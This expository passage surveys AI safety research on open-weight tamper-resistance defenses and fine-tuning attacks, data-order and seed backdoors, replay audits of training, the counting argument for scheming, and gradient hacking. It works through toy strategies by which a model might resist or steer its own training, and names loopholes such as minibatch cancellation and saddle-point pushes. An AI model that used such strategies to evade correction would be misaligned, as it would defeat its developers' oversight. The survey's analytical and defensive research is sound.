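Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, doubt that flattening the landscape can work by itself, because lower curvature allows a larger learning rate. They instead make the curvature so high that any stable learning rate is too small to be useful.

SpecDef uses the fact that different weights can compute the same function. In a network with output a × w × x, changing the weights a and w from 1 and 1 to 1,000 and 0.001 leaves every output the same. But it raises the largest Hessian eigenvalue from 2 to a million, so the highest stable learning rate for gradient descent falls from 1 to 0.000002. SpecDef makes a similar change to a few layers of a language model and adds layers that cancel the change's effect on the outputs.

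In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, a strong enough change made attempts to retrain dangerous biological knowledge diverge at every learning rate tested. Scores on ordinary benchmarks changed by at most about one percentage point. Muon and two other optimizers that adjust for curvature did not overcome the defense once the change was strong enough. By contrast, none of ten earlier defenses withstood ordinary fine-tuning when Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate.

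But they prove that an attacker who understands the defense can restore fast training using resources that grow only linearly with model size. The result covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing convergence, including their own. They therefore recommend such methods against accidental misuse, but expect them to give only limited protection against a skilled, motivated attacker.

An attacker often doesn't need to understand the defense. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defenses on four open-weight models by continuing to fine-tune the models on harmful examples. One defense uses SAM to make removed dangerous knowledge harder to restore. Each run made three passes through 9,000 examples at one of three learning rates.

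In all 72 runs with a defense, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On a scale from 0 to 1, harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average. For Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

In one case, a defense called VAA kept the Zephyr model's harmfulness below 0.07 at every learning rate, but even before the attack, that model was much less capable than the undefended Zephyr. In some other runs, the attack made the model harmful but also less capable, which partly defeats the attacker's purpose. Zloczower and colleagues used one seed per run and did not test immunization through condition numbers. Still, the defender has to choose a defense before release, while the attacker can decide afterward how long to train.

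*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) estimates that even an attack of thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. To its authors' knowledge, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developers reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI found that the versions it had deliberately fine-tuned for misuse did not reach its thresholds for high capability. This doesn't show that the model's safeguards would survive fine-tuning, because the result concerns how capable an attacker could make the model.

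Published results are also hard to compare because researchers use different attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) addresses this by applying the same nine attacks to 21 open-weight models.

### Tampering with data order and random numbers

Gradient noise averages to zero only if the examples in each minibatch are chosen at random. Someone who controls the order of the training data can make the noise push the weights in a particular direction without changing any example.

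The earlier problem with two training examples shows how the order of the data can change where SGD ends. Suppose a data set contains 500 copies of the example whose loss is lowest at θ = 1 and 500 copies of the one whose loss is lowest at θ = 3. If the order is random, SGD ends near θ = 2. If all the copies of the second example come last, SGD ends almost exactly at θ = 3, and inspecting the data set would not reveal the tampering because only the order has changed.

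Swapping the order of two minibatches changes the final weights only by terms proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, so slight changes in order have slight effects. An attacker therefore has more influence when the learning rate is high or when they can group similar examples over many steps.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) applies this idea to neural networks. It reports that a harmful order of training examples can slow or prevent learning, and can also create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular input triggers. The attacker must control the software that supplies the examples, and the damage varies with the order, the batch size and the task.

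Tampering with the initial weights is easy, but its effects are hard to predict. Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at the start could send an image classifier to a different valley, but this doesn't let an attacker choose which one. An attacker who can afford several runs could try different seeds and keep the result they want. If one run in ten has a certain flaw, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten runs will have it. Developers who train several models and release the best one select in the same way, for legitimate reasons. Repeating a large language model's pretraining ten times would usually be too expensive, but repeating its fine-tuning is much cheaper.

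Control over the random numbers can be more powerful for some simple models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues study a model that computes fixed random features of its input and trains only the final layer. They prove that someone who tampers with the random numbers that generate those features can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The proof assumes, as is standard in cryptography, that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve, and it does not cover deep networks in which training changes every layer.

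### Checking a run by replaying it

If a developer can't choose the seed or the data order freely, these kinds of tampering become much harder. One way to ensure this is to have the developer commit to the details of the run in advance and let an auditor repeat parts of it:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the data, the code and the settings. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about them, but any later change would no longer match it.
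2. A public source that the developer doesn't control then supplies a random number. The seed comes from this number, so the developer can't try many seeds and keep the best. The seed fixes the initial weights and the data order.
3. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state, and publishes its fingerprint.
4. Afterward, the auditor picks some of the segments between checkpoints, repeats the training steps in each, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

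Jia and colleagues used this kind of replay in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) to let a developer show that they had done the computation to train a model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud adapted it in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) to check which data went into a model.

Replaying a sample of segments takes much less compute than repeating the whole run, but it can miss brief tampering. If an auditor replays 50 of 1,000 segments, chosen at random, the chance of detecting tampering is above 99% when it affects 100 segments but only 5% when it affects one. Since small changes have the largest effect early in training, an auditor should always replay the first segments.

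Saving checkpoints also requires storage. A model with 1.6 billion weights takes up 6.4 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, and Adam's two running averages bring each checkpoint to about 19 gigabytes, so a thousand checkpoints would take about 19 terabytes.

The main technical problem is that an auditor who replays training on a different chip may not reproduce the saved checkpoint exactly, even if the developer was honest. If the auditor accepts small differences, a dishonest developer can hide small changes among them. Shorter segments leave less time for hardware differences to grow, but they require more checkpoints.

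Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, made the replay match exactly by having the developer and the auditor both compute at higher precision than they need and then round the results. Rounding usually removes small hardware differences, but two nearly equal results can still round differently if they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. For example, to two decimal places, 0.4249999 rounds to 0.42 and 0.4250001 rounds to 0.43. When a result is this close to a boundary, the developer records which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way.

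With this method, Srivastava and colleagues exactly reproduced the training of ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, with 117 million, on three types of NVIDIA chip. Their scheme is "optimistic" because it accepts the developer's account unless an auditor repeats the training and finds an error. The main alternative is a cryptographic proof that every computation was correct, which doesn't require repeating the training but is difficult to scale to large models.

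Training software can also remove the hardware differences at their source, as the software used for OPEN-1B does. That model is about 14 times the size of GPT-2 but far smaller than leading language models. DeepSeek-V4's training software suggests that repeatable training is practical for much larger models too, but an outside auditor would also need the data, checkpoints and suitable hardware.

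A successful replay shows that the developer followed the stated procedure, but a model trained on poisoned data would also pass this test. The auditor would also have to examine the data and the finished model, perhaps by measuring the model's local volume, which was smaller in Scherlis and Belrose's poisoned classifier than in the normal one.

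## Whether training favors misaligned models, and whether a model could influence its own training

A developer can follow the stated procedure exactly, pass every replay, and still produce a model that behaves badly in situations the training data never covered. *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (Gao, 2021) gives a contrived example. One network reads handwritten digits perfectly. A second does the same, but also checks whether the image contains the factors of a famous number that nobody has factored, and if so, outputs a plan for a catastrophe. No training image contains those factors, so the two networks have the same training loss.

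AI safety researchers worry that two language models could give the same helpful answers in training for different reasons. One answers helpfully because training has given it the goal of helping. The other has some unrelated long-term goal, and answers helpfully during training only because bad answers would lead its developers to change it. If both give the same answers on all the training data, their loss is the same, and which one SGD reaches depends on the other things that influence where it ends. Testing the finished model may not reveal which one it is, since Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues find in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) that models with identical outputs can behave differently after a single further update.

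### The counting argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model must understand how its developers are training it, and its goal must reach beyond the period over which training rewards it. The counting argument for expecting schemers has four steps:

1. A model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model must value the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
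2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, making staples or spreading happiness, as long as scheming is a good way to pursue it.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that do well in training than non-schemers that do.
4. Other things being equal, SGD will probably select a schemer.

The condition in step 2 is demanding because, as Carlsmith points out, training keeps adjusting the weights even when a model performs well. Once a model behaves well whatever its goal is, the content of the goal no longer affects the loss. The goal then lies along a flat direction of the loss landscape, and noise could carry it from one value to another. Good performance therefore might not protect the goal, contrary to the most common account, in which it removes the pressure on the goal to change.

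Carlsmith also doubts the move from step 3 to step 4, which treats SGD as a uniform draw from all the models that do well. He compares it to guessing where Bob ate dinner by counting the restaurants nearby. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but we don't know which food he prefers, the count is weak evidence about where he went.

A large imbalance in numbers might also be easy to overcome. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, a ratio that Carlsmith made up for illustration. If one step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps of selection against schemers would cancel the imbalance, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. However, this works only if something in training distinguishes schemers from non-schemers, and by assumption their answers do not. Carlsmith's main candidate is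 the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do, which uses capacity that could otherwise improve its performance. Another candidate is timing, because a long-term goal will sometimes reduce a model's reward before the model understands its training situation, and training will then push against that goal.

He therefore gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. Many different goals could lead to scheming, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless there is good reason to think that training avoids it. He calls this argument unprincipled and informal. Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods.

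### Counting functions or measuring volume

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction in a testable case. There are 100 million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 10,000, with 19,999 possible sums. Suppose we train a network to add using 992 of these pairs. A function chosen at random from those that fit the 992 answers has about a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any other sum right, so nearly all such functions fail on new problems. By the counting argument, the network should memorize its examples and fail on the rest, but in practice networks trained this way generalize to new problems.

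The network can also reach the bad solutions. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment that trained classifiers to fit the training data but fail on other images, much like the poisoned classifier in the local-volume study that Belrose later co-wrote. On a two-class task, these networks had less than 53% test accuracy, while ordinary SGD reached 98.5% despite passing close to many of the bad minima.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to outcomes when one has no reason to favor any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Dividing them into "schemer" and "non-schemer" makes scheming 50% likely, while dividing them into a long list of individual goals makes it nearly certain.

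They also argue that a model learns many habits that depend on context, and that its "goal" is a summary of the resulting behavior, not a separate part of the model whose content could be anything. Even an explicit internal objective might not produce coherent plans. They imagine a hospital system that generates many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a lawsuit. A wider search would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever, rather than plans to blackmail the hospital. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

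Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, and John Wentworth defended a corrected version of the argument in the comments. The addition example counts functions, but SGD moves through weights, and many more weight settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. Counting weight settings therefore correctly predicts that networks generalize. Another commenter argued that the corrected argument still favors misaligned goals, because a description that leaves the goal open is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness.

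This turns the counting argument into a version of the volume hypothesis. In Scherlis and Belrose's terms, the odds of a schemer depend on how much weight space schemers fill and on how strongly training favors an average point in that region, and counting goals doesn't determine either one. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each restricted weight has a one-in-ten chance of landing in its range. If the reasoning that scheming requires restricts 31 extra weights, that would cancel a 2^100 advantage for schemers. But if a helpful goal also takes 31 more restricted weights to specify than an arbitrary one, schemers would regain the advantage. Neither side has an estimate of these numbers for a real model.

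Experiments on generalization can't easily fill the gap. One commenter cites a model that Langosco and colleagues trained on a game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The model learned to go right rather than to collect the coin, but moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes corrected this. This shows that a little varied data can rule out a wrong goal in a simple model. A capable schemer, however, would collect the coin wherever it was, unless it could tell that nobody was checking. Good performance on new examples is evidence against memorization, but it doesn't distinguish an honest model from a schemer, because both would perform well.

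### Narrow and general misalignment

Emergent misalignment lets researchers measure and compare different solutions that fit the same data. If a developer fine-tunes a language model on bad medical advice, the model could learn a narrow solution, which gives bad advice about medicine and behaves normally otherwise, or a general one, which behaves badly on many subjects. Both fit the fine-tuning data, but training often reaches the general solution.

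Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in work from 2025 and 2026. To obtain the narrow solution, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's behavior outside medicine. The general solution reached a lower loss for a given size of weight change and better withstood random perturbations of the weights.

Needing a smaller weight change and withstanding perturbations both plausibly make a solution easier to reach. Weight decay penalizes the square of the weights' size, so if the weights start from zero, a solution that needs a change 1.5 times as large receives 2.25 times the penalty. A solution that withstands perturbations occupies a wider low-loss region, which noise and random sampling both tend to favor. But the rescaling objection applies to both measures, so the comparison is most informative when both solutions change the same weights in the same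 form.

The finding supports Belrose and Pope's method more than their optimism. It compares solutions by how easily training reaches them, as they recommend, but the broadly misaligned solution is the easier one to reach. The finding provides little evidence about schemers, because these models give openly harmful answers and don't hide a goal, and their developers trained them on harmful data. Fine-tuning also starts from a pretrained model that may already represent a generally harmful character, which would make the general solution easier to reach than in a training run that starts from random weights.

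### Gradient hacking

Developers choose the learning rate, the data and the optimizer, and outsiders may tamper with them. In theory, a sufficiently capable model might also influence its own training. Its outputs determine the loss on each example, and the loss determines the gradient, so a model that understood the process could choose outputs that produce particular updates. Researchers call this gradient hacking. The idea goes back to a footnote in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

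*Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (Ngo, 2022) defines gradient hacking as a model using knowledge about possible courses of training to influence its own training over the medium term, even if the effects later disappear. The knowledge must be something the training algorithm doesn't use, such as the shape of the loss landscape some distance away. Ngo treats the definition as preliminary, and has since adopted "credit hacking" as the broader term, keeping "gradient hacking" for strategies that exploit gradient descent itself.

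As Gao explains, the loss for a fixed data set is a fixed function of all the weights, so the model does not alter the landscape. A gradient hacker is just a point on that landscape from which ordinary gradient descent happens to move in a direction that suits the hacker's goal. It can appear to reshape the landscape if one looks only at the rest of the network and holds the hacker's own weights constant, but training changes those weights too.

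The main obstacle to a model influencing its own training is that gradient descent changes every weight that contributes to the loss at the same time. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes a strategy in which one part of a network makes another part give worse outputs. Gradient descent alters the part that carries out the strategy, the inputs that part relies on, its connections to the rest of the network, and the part whose outputs it worsens. All these changes make the strategy less effective.

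### Threatening to fail

In *Gradient hacking* (2019), Hubinger suggested that a model could protect its goal by checking whether the goal had changed and failing badly if it had. Any change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would never make the change, and the model would never have to fail. According to *(Extremely) Naive Gradient Hacking Doesn't Work* (2022), he no longer endorses this example.

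The gradient measures only the slope at the current weights. Suppose a weight x represents some trait, and the ordinary loss is ½(x − 1)², so that training favors x = 1. Suppose also that the model tries to keep x near zero by failing badly whenever x is above 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent from x = 0 raises x steadily and crosses the threshold at step 69, because the failure above the threshold doesn't change the gradient below it. Ngo's *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021) predicts that the weight will then bounce back and forth across the threshold until something else changes. Making failure random, with a probability that rises with x, doesn't help the model in reinforcement learning, because training responds only to rewards the model receives.

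The strategy could instead make performance gradually worse as x rises. Let c be a weight that sets the strength of the strategy, and let the loss be

½(x − 1)² + ½c²x²

If c stayed fixed, x would settle at 1/(1 + c²), which is 0.1 for c = 3, and the strategy would work forever. But c also has a gradient, cx². With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent lowers c by about 0.0003 per step at first. As c falls, x rises, which makes c fall faster. After about 3,000 steps, c is near 1 and x is about halfway to the value that training favors.

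A stronger strategy lasts longer. With c = 10, x starts at about 0.01 and takes roughly 260,000 steps to get halfway, which may be longer than the whole training run. But the stability limit caps this advantage. The curvature along x is 1 + c², which must stay below 2/η = 200, so c can't remain above about 14. If c starts higher, growing swings in x push it back down, as in the self-stabilization cycle at the edge of stability.

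Because Adam rescales each weight's steps, it would reduce c from 10 to 1 in around 900 steps at the same learning rate. This is consistent with Conjecture's view that the better an optimizer handles uneven curvature, the less opportunity there is for gradient hacking.

The example makes the strategy look more feasible than it may be, because it assumes that the strategy depends on a single weight and that the model can detect x accurately and respond to it. A real strategy would need many weights, each subject to its own gradient. However, Ngo suggests that a strategy based on general reasoning and knowledge of the world might be robust, because the same weights also help the model do well on ordinary tasks. The strategy could then have a large effect on other weights before training removes it.

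### Two attempts to get around the obstacle

In another toy model, a worse network seems to win. A large network mixes two smaller ones, an honest one with zero loss and a misaligned one with share s of the total. The misaligned network deliberately performs worse when its share is small, with a loss of 0.2/s − 0.1. If the total loss is the weighted average of the two, it equals

s × (0.2/s − 0.1) = 0.2 − 0.1s

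This falls as s rises. If the misaligned part starts with a 10% share of the network, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 raises that share to 100% within 9,000 steps, even though removing the part would bring the loss to zero.

The result depends on holding everything except s fixed. The number 0.2 comes from weights inside the misaligned network. If gradient descent can change that number too, it falls ten times as fast as s rises. After about 190 steps, the deliberate failures have disappeared, and the misaligned network's share has grown only from 10% to 12%. The model also assumes that the misaligned network can detect its own share and that losses combine by simple averaging, which is not generally true.

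A commenter on Ngo's earlier post proposed redundancy instead. Suppose two separate mechanisms would each make the model fail if its goal changed. Removing one doesn't improve performance while the other remains, so the gradient on each is close to zero. Another commenter replied that if both mechanisms respond to the same internal signal, gradient descent will change the weights that compute the signal. It is also unclear how training would create the second mechanism, which has no use unless somebody designed it as a backup.

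Researchers at EleutherAI, an open research group, tried to construct a gradient hacker by hand. *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* reports that they found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. A commenter on Hubinger's post describes a small experiment in which ordinary further training removed an error planted in a network built to resist correction.

### When the loss is already perfect

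Hubinger was later concerned with a model that already fits its training data perfectly. Ordinary training then doesn't push x up, and the strategy only has to counteract random drift and any other biases SGD has. In the example, the loss becomes ½c²x². At x = 0, the loss and its gradient with respect to c are both zero, so full-batch gradient descent leaves the strategy in place.

Minibatch noise can still weaken the strategy. If noise keeps x jittering around zero, the average gradient on c is no longer zero and c shrinks. Label noise produces the same drift toward flatter parts of a valley, since a smaller c means less curvature along x. With a learning rate of 0.01, noise of variance 1 along x and c starting at 3, the strategy would take about 90,000 steps to disappear. The drift stops if the gradient noise vanishes along with the loss. Weight decay would also shrink c.

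Ngo doubts that this case matters much, because the most capable models will train on tasks too complex for them to perform perfectly. Language models in pretraining are also far from zero loss.

### A push at a saddle point

Ngo suggests that a model could influence its training more easily at a saddle point, where a small push can have a large effect on where training goes. In the earlier saddle ½(x² − y²), the sign of y determines which side the run descends. With a learning rate of 0.1 and gradient noise of about 0.01 along y, each side is equally likely. A constant push of 0.0044 in the gradient, less than half the typical size of the noise, would send the run to the chosen side about 98% of the time.

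Such a push partly avoids the main obstacle because it doesn't have to last. About 90% of its effect comes from the first 24 steps, and in that time gradient descent may barely change the strategy's weights. The run then continues down the chosen side even if training later removes the strategy.

To use a saddle to influence its training, the model would have to recognize that its weights are near one, identify the direction of negative curvature among billions of dimensions, and work out which outputs would move the weights that way. Nothing in ordinary training gives it this information. At some saddles, no output would work. For example, no choice of output can separate two duplicate neurons.

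Timing is another obstacle to a model influencing its own training. In Kwok and colleagues' image classifiers, tiny changes mattered most at the start of training, when a network has learned almost nothing and so has no strategy to carry out. A model could more plausibly influence its training during fine-tuning, because it is already capable when fine-tuning begins and small perturbations can still change which valley it reaches.

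### Where real training leaves room

These arguments describe gradient descent in an ideal form, which real training only approximates. Conjecture lists several differences that a gradient hacker might in theory exploit:

- Developers usually clip gradients, which limits the size of an update, so very large weights could take many steps to change.
- Regions with very uneven curvature slow gradient descent down, as in the example with c = 10.
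- Some architectures contain parts that gradients don't pass through.
- Minibatches average the gradients of several examples, so a strategy might raise the loss on some and lower it on others in a way that protects its own weights.

Developers can observe the first three without understanding the model's internals, by recording which gradients they clip, estimating the Hessian, and inspecting the architecture. Conjecture considers only the cancellation within minibatches hard to detect. That strategy would also require the model to coordinate its answers across examples it processes separately, without knowing which ones share a minibatch. Coordination would be easier if the data order were predictable, which is another reason to randomize the order.

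In Gao's classification, a gradient hacker must sit at a minimum of the ordinary loss, exploit a flaw that keeps the optimizer from reaching a minimum, or change the loss itself by influencing the training data. A misaligned model at a minimum would persist without any strategy, so the question is how likely SGD is to reach it. Gao suspects this is unlikely, partly because the gradient can't help build a harmful mechanism that never affects the loss. The flaws in the optimizer include rounding errors and the fact that most large training runs end before they converge.

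A model could influence its own training most directly through the data, because it wouldn't need to keep any weights from being changed by gradient updates. In reinforcement learning, a model that never tries an action never receives the reward for it, so training can't reinforce that action until random exploration finds it. A model pretrained on a fixed data set has no such control, except that its outputs can appear on the internet and slowly enter the training data of later models.

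Hubinger proposes examining a model's internal workings throughout training instead of only at the end. Otherwise, a model that became deceptive partway through could, in principle, steer later updates so that the final version behaved the same way but no longer contained the reasoning an inspector would look for. The checks would have to start before the model could hide anything and use few enough resources to be repeated many times.
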